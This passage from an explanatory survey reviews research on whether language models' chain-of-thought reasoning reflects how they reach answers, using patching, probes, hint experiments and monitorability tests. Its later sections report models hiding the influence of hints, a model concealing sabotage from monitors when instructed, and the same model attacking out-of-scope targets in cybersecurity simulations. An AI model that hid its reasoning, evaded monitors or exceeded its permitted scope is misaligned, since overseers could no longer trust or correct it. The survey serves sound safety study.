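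The result for the underlying fact supports this reading. The model can learn who Tavo's teacher is only from the prompt, so a correct answer must depend on that fact. Yet patching it produced the target only 83% of the time. Evidently, either patching misses some real dependence or the model makes mistakes afterwards. Editing the text produced the target 88.2% of the time, so 83% isn't an upper limit on how much the answers depend on anything.

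This explanation has gaps too. A patch at layer 4 should have done much better than one at layer 8, because it leaves the original name readable in fewer layers, but it flipped only 78.3% of answers. It is also unclear why the difference between the two methods shrinks from 20.2 points on two-step lookups to 6.6 on six-step ones. A useful next experiment would be to patch the first layer's output as well, so that the original name survives almost nowhere.

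### When a patch does more than an edit

At Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a case where text edits had *less* effect than patches. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in steps, for example:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers changed the second "511" in the text to "611", and the next sum became 641 in only 21.1% of 256 problems. They then left the text unchanged and patched the activations for the same number one layer at a time. Patches in roughly layers 5 to 19 mostly changed the sum to 641, while patches in earlier and later layers mostly left it at 541. A researcher who patched only layer 3 would therefore conclude that the model ignores the number it has just written, even though patching layer 12 mostly changes the sum.

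The late patches probably fail because the next token has already taken what it needs. To explain the early ones, Kang and colleagues propose that the first layers detect that something is wrong with the edited number, and that the network then draws on other sources. They tested this by forcing the network to use attention weights recorded from other addition problems:

| Change to the text or the network | Next sum followed the change |
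|---|---|
| First "511" edited | 9.4% |
| Second "511" edited | 21.1% |
| Second edited, attention weights from other edited problems | 14.7% |
| Second edited, attention weights from unedited problems | 73.3% |
| Both edited | 100% |

The sum usually followed the edit when the model was forced to use attention weights from ordinary runs, but not when it was forced to use weights from edited runs, so forcing the weights can't explain the difference. Kang and colleagues also raised the rate at which the sum followed the edit, from 21.1% to 56.6%, by subtracting an internal direction that they call "doubt" and that other researchers had linked to backtracking. They consider the evidence on how the network marks an edited number inconclusive.

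The title compares the reasoning to Schrödinger's cat because measuring whether a step matters seems to change whether it does. The last row of the table suggests a less mysterious explanation, that the model reacts to a disagreement between the two copies and not to the error itself. When both copies were edited, the model followed the false sum 111 + 400 = 611 every time. In an ordinary run the copies always agree, so the 100% may be a better guide than the 21.1% to how much the number normally matters.

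The same thing happened at the end of the reasoning, where the model states the total twice before giving its answer. Editing only the second statement never changed the answer, but editing both changed it 99.2% of the time. Some steps showed a less clear pattern, and the layer had the largest effect in the step described here.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

Patching can show that a step matters, but the model may also have favored an answer before it wrote the first step. Researchers check for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal values.

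Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, took the values at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the values for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the averages as a direction. A new question scores high if its values point along that direction. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen 2.5 7B they found:

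| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Judging social behavior | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

On three of the four tasks, the model's eventual answer was almost entirely predictable before it had written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues say that the probes generally do worse on tasks where reasoning helps more. The anachronisms task, in the first row, is an exception, because reasoning added 11.8 points there, more than on logical deduction, but the probe was perfect.

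The probe might predict the answer before the model has settled on it. It could be detecting an early leaning that the reasoning then confirms, or a general concept such as "implausible" that both the reasoning and the answer draw on. To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its internal values while it wrote. This flipped more than half of the answers that had been correct. Random directions of the same length flipped fewer, although at high strengths their flip rate also approached 50%, the rate expected if the model could no longer reason and was guessing.

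Steered models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer. In other cases the models stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence of a route to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. But they steered at every token after the prompt, including those of the answer. The steering may have affected the answer only at the end, in which case it isn't evidence of a decision made at the start. Steering only at the colon would be a better test. In the one model they tried that was trained to reason at length, the probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

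### Sub-answers that form during the reasoning

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using a different kind of problem. In a problem such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", the model has to work out that B is 5 before it can get A. They trained separate probes for each token, layer and variable, and recorded the best accuracy before and after the reasoning began.

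Before Qwen2.5-7B began reasoning, the best probe identified the value of variable B 50.5% of the time and the value of A only 17.9%. During the reasoning, both figures rose above 97%. Across nine models, no probe identified A more than 26% of the time before the reasoning began. A value typically became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. When a problem contained a third variable that the question didn't require, no probe could reliably identify its value at any point, so the model apparently didn't compute it in an easily readable form.

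They then patched in activations from a run on another problem of the same form, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the written reasoning fixed and checked whether the answer changed to the other problem's. Patches to the reasoning often produced that answer, especially patches to the most recent equations, while patches to the problem statement had little effect. This is close to a test of the direct path, because it changes how the network represents the input while keeping the label the same. The test is incomplete because patching four layers leaves the original problem readable in the others.

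Kudo and colleagues think the type of task explains most of the disagreement with an earlier version of Cox's study. A sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" requires knowledge that the network can retrieve in a single pass, but if A depends on B, A can't be calculated until B is known. The probes did worst on logical deduction, the only task in Cox's set that seems to need several dependent steps. The lookups about invented people also need dependent steps, and most patches to the reasoning there changed the answer. Similarly, cutting the reasoning short changed many answers in algebra but few in easy science.

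The structure of the task is a better guide than how much accuracy a model gains from reasoning. Anachronisms show this in one direction, and Gemma 2 2B's results on logical deduction show it in the other. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma's accuracy on that task (62.4% without, 62.2% with), yet its AUC was only 0.688. Its reasoning may have changed many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, as the Anthropic model's did on logic questions.

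Task type doesn't fully explain the results. Three-digit addition has steps that depend on earlier ones, but gpt-oss-20b can do it without writing them down, and the patching results depended on which copies of a number the researchers changed. Many practical labels fall into this middle category. The refund agent's label does because the network can compare two dates as it reads them.

### Copying reasoning into a direct answer

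In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied internal values from a model's reasoning into a run without reasoning, rather than disturbing the reasoning itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B each GSM8K math problem twice, telling it to reason the first time and to give only the answer the second. Accuracy was 84.6% with reasoning and 8.7% without. They then copied the internal values at a single token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

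At least one such patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, though the model's own reasoning had been right only 84.6% of the time. However, the researchers tried a patch from every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers, which means roughly 2,500 attempts for a 150-token solution. Individual patches succeeded far less often, about 20% of the time in the early layers and 31% in the middle ones. When they replaced the values in successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of those patches still worked.

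Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual tokens of the reasoning encode information that solves the task, but their other results suggest that many patches just undid the instruction not to reason. The model could write up to 400 tokens after a patch. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full step-by-step reasoning, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only an answer. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, although the model would rarely have finished the calculation by then. Patching verbs also worked better than patching the results of sums.

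This experiment measures whether the values are *sufficient* to change an answer elsewhere. It doesn't show that the model used them in the original run.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, made a similar transfer with selected features of the internal values. It raised the probability of the right answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. But their "reasoning" condition was a prompt with three worked examples, and they took the values from the end of the prompt. The result therefore concerns the influence of those examples, not of steps the model wrote for the problem it was given.

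### The CoT Mediation Index

Some researchers have tried to express the influence of reasoning as a single number per layer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compare a prompt that contains reasoning with one that doesn't. They copy values from the second into the first at the reasoning tokens and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning. The *CoT Mediation Index* is

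CMI = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

with negative values counted as zero. If the log-probability falls by 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, CMI is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, so the index reflects how specific the effect is to the reasoning tokens, and not how large it is. It isn't mediation in the sense of a share of the input's total effect.

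On 20 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, the average score over all layers was 0.123 for the highest-scoring model, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, no score was higher than 0.0092. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call such cases *bypass*, in which a model writes plausible reasoning but computes its answer another way.

The prompts don't support that description. For TruthfulQA, the "with reasoning" version contains the question, the sentence "Let's think step by step" and the answer, with no reasoning in between for the model to bypass. For StrategyQA, the "reasoning" consists of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, which the model didn't write. This probably largely explains why Qwen3-4B scored zero here, even though most patches to its own steps changed its answers in the lookup experiment.

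The prompts for GSM8K do contain worked solutions. On 20 GSM8K problems, DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, scored from 0 to 0.868, with five scores of exactly zero. The researchers suggest that it relied more on the reasoning when it initially had little confidence in the answer. The top-scoring problem fits this, but the model was even less confident on one of the problems that scored zero.

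A low patching score at one layer doesn't prove that the answer is independent of the step, because attention can carry information from the reasoning to other tokens early in the network. If layer 5 has already moved the result of a step to the answer's position, patching the step at layer 20 doesn't change the answer, even though the answer depends on that step. This happened in the lookup experiment, where patches to Qwen3-4B's steps stopped working by layer 20. An average over all layers therefore underestimates how much the answer depends on reasoning that the network uses early.

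### Shared concepts and their causal effect

A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that translates a model's internal values into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often treat these features as concepts because many respond to a recognizable topic or kind of text. Finding the same concepts active when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning does not alone show that the reasoning reflects how the model decides.

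Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether this overlap has a causal effect on the answer. They used five models and four sets of questions, and kept the cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. For each case, they found the features active at the answer position in both runs, subtracted them from the run without reasoning, and measured Δ*p*, the drop in the probability of the answer.

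The overlap was generally high, but it barely predicted the causal effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δ*p*, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The ratio of these figures, or *lift*, is 1.08. A developer who sees that the reasoning and the direct answer involve the same concepts therefore learns almost nothing about whether removing those concepts would change the answer.

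Removing the shared features as a group lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of random active features, which had almost no effect. Removing the same number of the strongest features lowered it slightly more than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter largely because they include the strong ones.

A high Δ*p* shows that the model's direct answer and its answer after written reasoning have a common basis. Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δ*p* as evidence that the reasoning is faithful, but it is also compatible with reasoning written after the fact. If the refund agent decides as soon as it reads the customer's message, a concept like "eligible" would be active both when it answers directly and when it writes its label first. Removing the concept would lower the probability of "yes" in both cases, even though the label had no effect.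 Wang and colleagues also found features with a large effect that had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

The choice of layer mattered here too. In Llama 3.1 8B, Δ*p* could differ by as much as 0.3 between neighboring layers, while it varied much less in the Qwen3 models. On logic questions, the effect peaked at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the peak or the average. The peak is riskier, because the highest of several dozen noisy measurements will look large even if there is no effect. Researchers who report it should compare it with the peak of a control measured at the same number of layers.

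### Corrupted inputs, scores and backups

Many patching experiments work in the other direction. They damage the input so that the model fails, then copy values back from an undamaged run to find which ones restore the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that the methods used to damage the input and score the result can both change which parts of a network appear important.

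Damaging an input by adding random noise to a word's values can put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Replacing the word with another suitable word mostly avoids this problem. The lookup and arithmetic experiments use such replacements, so both of their runs are normal problems with normal answers. The patched run is still unusual, because some layers contain Mirp and the rest contain Dosk.

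The scores used to measure a patch's effect can also mislead. Mehrafarin and colleagues measure how far a patch moves the model from its original answer by dividing the fall in that answer's probability by the probability left after the patch. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the score is 0.85 / 0.05 = 17. A fall from 0.0018 to 0.0001 also scores 17, although the model was already very unlikely to give that answer. A plain difference in probability separates these two cases, but it is small when a patch makes a very confident model somewhat less confident. Counting how often a patch changes the answer to a predicted target is easier to interpret than either score, but it misses every effect too small to change the answer.

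As with deleted labels, backup mechanisms can make an important component look idle. Kang and colleagues point out that a patch may also activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use, making an unimportant component appear to control the answer. Even when a patch changes the answer to the predicted target, a dormant pathway could have carried the new name to the answer. Patching random positions, as in the lookup experiment, gives some idea of how often a patched-in value takes effect where it shouldn't.

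Patching also requires access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can't do it on the commercial models that most people use. The models in these studies are all open, and none has more than about 34 billion parameters.

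## Hint experiments and what the stated reasoning leaves out

Patching requires access to a model's internal values, but anyone who can send questions to a model can run a *hint experiment*. The researcher adds a hint toward one answer to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researcher knows one cause of that answer and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

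### Planting a cue and counting mentions

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a wrong option, and the model answers again.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. A person or another model counts how often the reasoning in those cases credits the hint.

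Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option always had the same letter, and the models often chose that letter on the next question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In their stated reasoning, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option they had picked.

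Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint and two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omission.

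Young gave similar hints to 12 open models on 498 questions, which produced 10,276 changed answers. Two automatic methods then judged the reasoning. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models. The table shows the share of cases in which each method found an acknowledgment:

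| Hint | Changed answers | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

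The mention rate for the professor hint depends heavily on the judge. Nearly all of the reasoning used words associated with the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of it as relying on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's overall mention rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's group had found. Young suggests that this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed. A mention rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge. Within Young's study, rates still ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

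A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 such cases and found that 55.4% mentioned the hint only in the reasoning and 11.8% mentioned it in neither place. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select one option, so they had little reason to discuss a professor in a short answer. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

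### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for omitted influences in ordinary questions, because planted hints are artificial. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that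 something other than geography made the model favor "no".

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model was much more accurate on one than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. When they let Claude reason for longer, its rate rose slightly because it invented grounds for answering some questions it had previously declined to answer.

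Claude 3.7 Sonnet did poorly with planted hints and almost perfectly here, but the two percentages are shares of different things. The 25% is a share of only the answers that a known hint had changed, while the 0.04% is a share of all question pairs, and on most of those the model probably had no strong lean to report.

The researchers also caution that they have not established the order of cause and effect. The model may lean towards "no" first and then produce an argument for it. Or the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may lead to the answer. In that case the model would actually reach its answer through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the effect of the wording. Probes found some trace of the lean before the reasoning began, which favors the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

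### Reasoning that carries a hint without mentioning it

When reasoning omits a hint that changed the answer, it doesn't fully explain what caused the answer, but the answer may still depend on that reasoning. In an example from Zaman and Srivastava, a hint led a model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. The reasoning never mentions the hint, but a reader can see the strained step, and correcting that step might correct the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the general point that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still leave out information in the prompt that matters.

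To test this, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and swapped it between prompts, much as Paul and colleagues did. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the prompt but supplied the reasoning the model had written with the hint present. To measure the direct effect, they kept the hint but supplied the reasoning the model had written without it.

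With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of the sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. When metadata gave the answer away, most of the effect was generally direct. Qwen-3 32B was an exception, because the reasoning it wrote after seeing the metadata made the hinted option *less* likely. The effect was mostly indirect when black squares marked the hinted option.

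These results show that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, but they don't rule out that the model chose its answer before writing the reasoning. If the hint leads the model to choose C and the model then writes a justification ending with "so the answer is C", supplying that text will raise the probability of C even without the hint. Ending the supplied text just before it first names an option would help separate the effect of the argument from that of the stated conclusion.

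Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions occur because the stated reasoning is brief. They drew 128 responses to each question and estimated how often a group of 16 would include at least one that credited the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, the estimate was close to 90% with the professor hint but stayed low with the metadata hint. They take the high figure as a sign that the model uses the professor's opinion each time but only sometimes has room to mention it.

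Chance alone would produce much the same figures. With one response per question, Gemma credited the professor in about 17% of the changed answers on ARC-Easy, and the metadata in 0.4%. If each of 16 responses independently had a 17% chance of including a mention, about 95% of groups would contain at least one. At 0.4%, about 7% would. In the Anthropic study, reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which is also evidence against brevity as the reason for the omissions. The model that judged these responses found only 31% of the acknowledgments that people found in a sample, so the mention rates are rough.

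Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling reasoning faithful only if it is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. By this definition, leaving out a decisive hint makes the reasoning unfaithful, however large the hint's indirect effect, though the reasoning doesn't have to record every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava instead ask whether the text matches the reasoning the model carries out, and treat completeness as a separate question.

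Much of this dispute is about the word "faithful". Both sides accept that the hint changed the answer and that a reader could not have learned this from the text. The reader's purpose determines whether the stated reasoning must be complete or the answer must depend on it. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis needs complete reasoning, while a doctor who wants to correct the diagnosis by correcting a step needs the diagnosis to depend on that step. Researchers often promise that the stated reasoning will show what influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine.

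### The argument from necessity

Using a hint takes almost no work, since the model only has to copy a letter. Hint experiments may therefore overstate how much the stated reasoning leaves out on tasks that a model can't do without writing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this case in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

Like nostalgebraist, they start from the fact that a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text. They add that people can normally understand what models write, because models learn from human writing. So if a harmful act requires long planning, part of the plan should be visible to a *monitor*, a person or program that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious content.

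Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which could disappear with different training. They also concede that necessity guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning is in the text, so the incriminating part might be missing. Some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and a model that can do more reasoning inside the network needs to write less.

Emmons and colleagues tested the idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and attributed earlier failures to tasks where the model could work out its answer internally and then justify it. According to Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), monitors performed perfectly or nearly so on tasks that did require written reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that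 *MonitorBench* also found monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final response than when a condition shaped the steps before it.

Bürger and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Even if a model has to write out some steps to reach its answer, it may not have to write about a particular influence on that answer. In a diagnosis, for example, it might have to convert laboratory values step by step in writing but be able to account for the patient's age in a single pass, without mentioning it.

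They removed one fact at a time from the prompt and drew at least 1,000 responses with the fact and 1,000 without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct answers with the fact and *p*₀ the share without it. At least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ of the correct answers given with the fact must have been influenced by it. If a model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, that minimum is 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%. If the reasoning credited the patient's sex in only 1% of correct responses, it would disclose the influence in at most one in twenty of the answers affected. This method also accounts for answers the model would have reached anyway, which a simple hint experiment can wrongly attribute to the hint.

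In the main test, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions. Bürger and colleagues kept only cases that it diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time without reasoning, so it was very unlikely to have settled on the right answer before it began to write. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never credited either in its reasoning.

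They then checked whether these facts affected the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, stopped at the point where its answer settled, and inserted the fact while keeping the network's record of the reasoning fixed. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence apparently passed through reasoning that did not mention these facts. The patient's sex may slightly change how the model weighs other evidence at many points, without any step devoted to it, but the researchers leave the mechanism open.

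This is better evidence than the hint experiments that stated reasoning can mediate an answer without being complete, because the model needed its reasoning and no one had planted a suggested answer. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a long calculation about one subject will leave visible signs of that subject. Bürger and colleagues expect that claim to hold. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. They also assume that a fact with a sizable effect belongs in the reasoning, but some people would not expect a doctor to cite the patient's sex every time it shifted a judgment.

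### Measurements on GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues urged developers to publish tests of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning. OpenAI has said it will include such results in its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models, for as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. It uses tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in which a second model reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about it. The question may be whether a planted hint influenced the answer, which steps the first model took, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a programming task.

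These tests measure how useful the stated reasoning is to a reader. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor detects by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72. A mention rate doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model could score perfectly by claiming that everything in the prompt influenced it. Bürger and colleagues object that hint experiments can't reliably identify the innocent cases, because a hint may have influenced a response that the model could also have given without it.

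OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only the reasoning did substantially worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and more often wrote none or almost none. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but not in every test. On one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often than Sol's did, so here the answer was sometimes more informative than the reasoning, the reverse of the usual pattern in Young's open models.

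Two other findings weaken the argument from necessity. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model could still do many more tasks than earlier models could. Astra also followed instructions about the style or content of its reasoning far more often. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this as a warning sign, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also do so to mislead a monitor.

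OpenAI also tested that possibility by instructing Astra to conceal unwanted actions. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed more of these actions than they had with the earlier model. In one such test, a specialized monitor that also saw the model's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI says that Astra seems unable to hide reasoning that a task requires, which would leave the core of the necessity argument intact. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the evidence in the card does not justify that claim.

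The card also includes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute that comes closer to testing dependence. Astra was given simulated cybersecurity challenges with rules about which systems were in scope. In a subset of runs where violations were especially likely, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, but then often attacked targets that were out of scope. Someone who read only the first part of that reasoning could easily have expected the model to comply.

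But Astra's behavior did depend on how the rules were worded. When they did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute's researchers edited them to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute adds that the model often suspected it was in a simulation and may act differently elsewhere. Astra was also free to write new reasoning under the edited rules, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from changes in what it wrote about scope.

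## Designs and training that force the answer through the label

Some researchers block the direct path from input to answer with a bottleneck, which hides the input from the part of the model that answers. Others leave the path open and train the model to rely on it less.

### Answering from a few selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks. A *selector* reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a *predictor* sees only those words. They trained the pair to predict star ratings from beer reviews. If a review gives a beer five stars for its look, the selector should pick a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody showed it which words to pick. The two networks learned together to minimize

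prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

where λ₁ favors short selections and λ₂ favors whole phrases. When the selector picked 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of its choices came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. An attention model managed 80.6% with 13% of the words.

Joint training of this kind is unstable, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the parts separately. They first trained an ordinary classifier on whole texts and used its attention weights or gradients to score each word. They kept the highest-scoring words and trained a second classifier on those alone. Attention may be a poor guide to what the first classifier used, but that doesn't matter here, because the second classifier cannot use anything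 else. The table shows the best F1 score for each design:

| Task | Share of text kept | Whole text | Lei and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

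Separate training lowered scores by between 0.01 and 0.09. The largest drop was on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only about three words. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) found that models trained this way also perform about as well as models that read the whole text when the test texts come from a different source than the training data.

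The design guarantees which words the predictor saw. It doesn't explain why the selector picked them, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

### When "the" means a positive review

Suppose that a selector may pass on only one word, and that it has learned the following habit together with its predictor:

| Review | Word passed on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The acting is superb and the plot is a joy" | the | Positive |
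| "The acting is dreadful and the plot is a mess" | a | Negative |

Both reviews contain "the" and "a", so the selector can choose either word. It classifies the review as positive because of "superb" and passes on "the", which the predictor has learned to treat as a sign of a positive review. The answers are always right, and mediation is 100%, because replacing "the" with "a" in the label reverses them. But a reader can't learn from the label why the review was classified as positive. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" makes the selector pass on "a" instead, and the answer becomes negative even though "the" is still in the review.

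Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a *Trojan explanation*. To test whether it could occur with real selectors, they had another network predict the system's decision from only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. On film reviews, the network was right 69.1% of the time for the jointly trained design and 54.2% for the separately trained one, against 50% for guessing. On news articles with four topics, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%, against 25% for guessing. On the medical trials, the joint design's positions revealed almost nothing about the decision.

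As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, these results don't prove that the predictors used the positions. The positions also reveal the length of a text, which may differ between positive and negative reviews for reasons unrelated to the selection. A second test partly addresses this by showing that selection made simple counts more informative. The numbers of selected words, punctuation marks and capital letters predicted the joint system's decisions on film reviews 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts over the whole review.

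Joint training rewards the selector whenever the predictor succeeds, so it doesn't discourage the selector from encoding the answer in the positions it picks. Separate training fixes the selection before the predictor learns anything, which may explain why the positions revealed less about the answer. But the predictor can still learn any accidental pattern in the selection.

A selector can also pass on a sensible word that conceals why the word was chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes on "disappointed". If the film had been about Hawaii, the answer would have been positive. A reader who sees only "disappointed" would think the system had made an innocent mistake.

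Their remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor decides from the whole text, and the selector then looks for words from which the predictor would reach the same decision. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and it guarantees that the words support the decision. But the answer now comes directly from the text and no longer depends on the label, which is chosen afterward. This may suit an auditor, but not a teacher who wants to correct a mark, because the correction wouldn't change the answer.

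### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used named concepts as the label instead of words from the input. For an x-ray of a knee, the first part of their model scores ten findings, such as bone spurs, and the second part computes the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A radiologist who thinks an apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that score, and the second part recalculates the severity without the image. If the second part also received the x-ray, nobody could isolate the effect of one finding. Another version identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing color.

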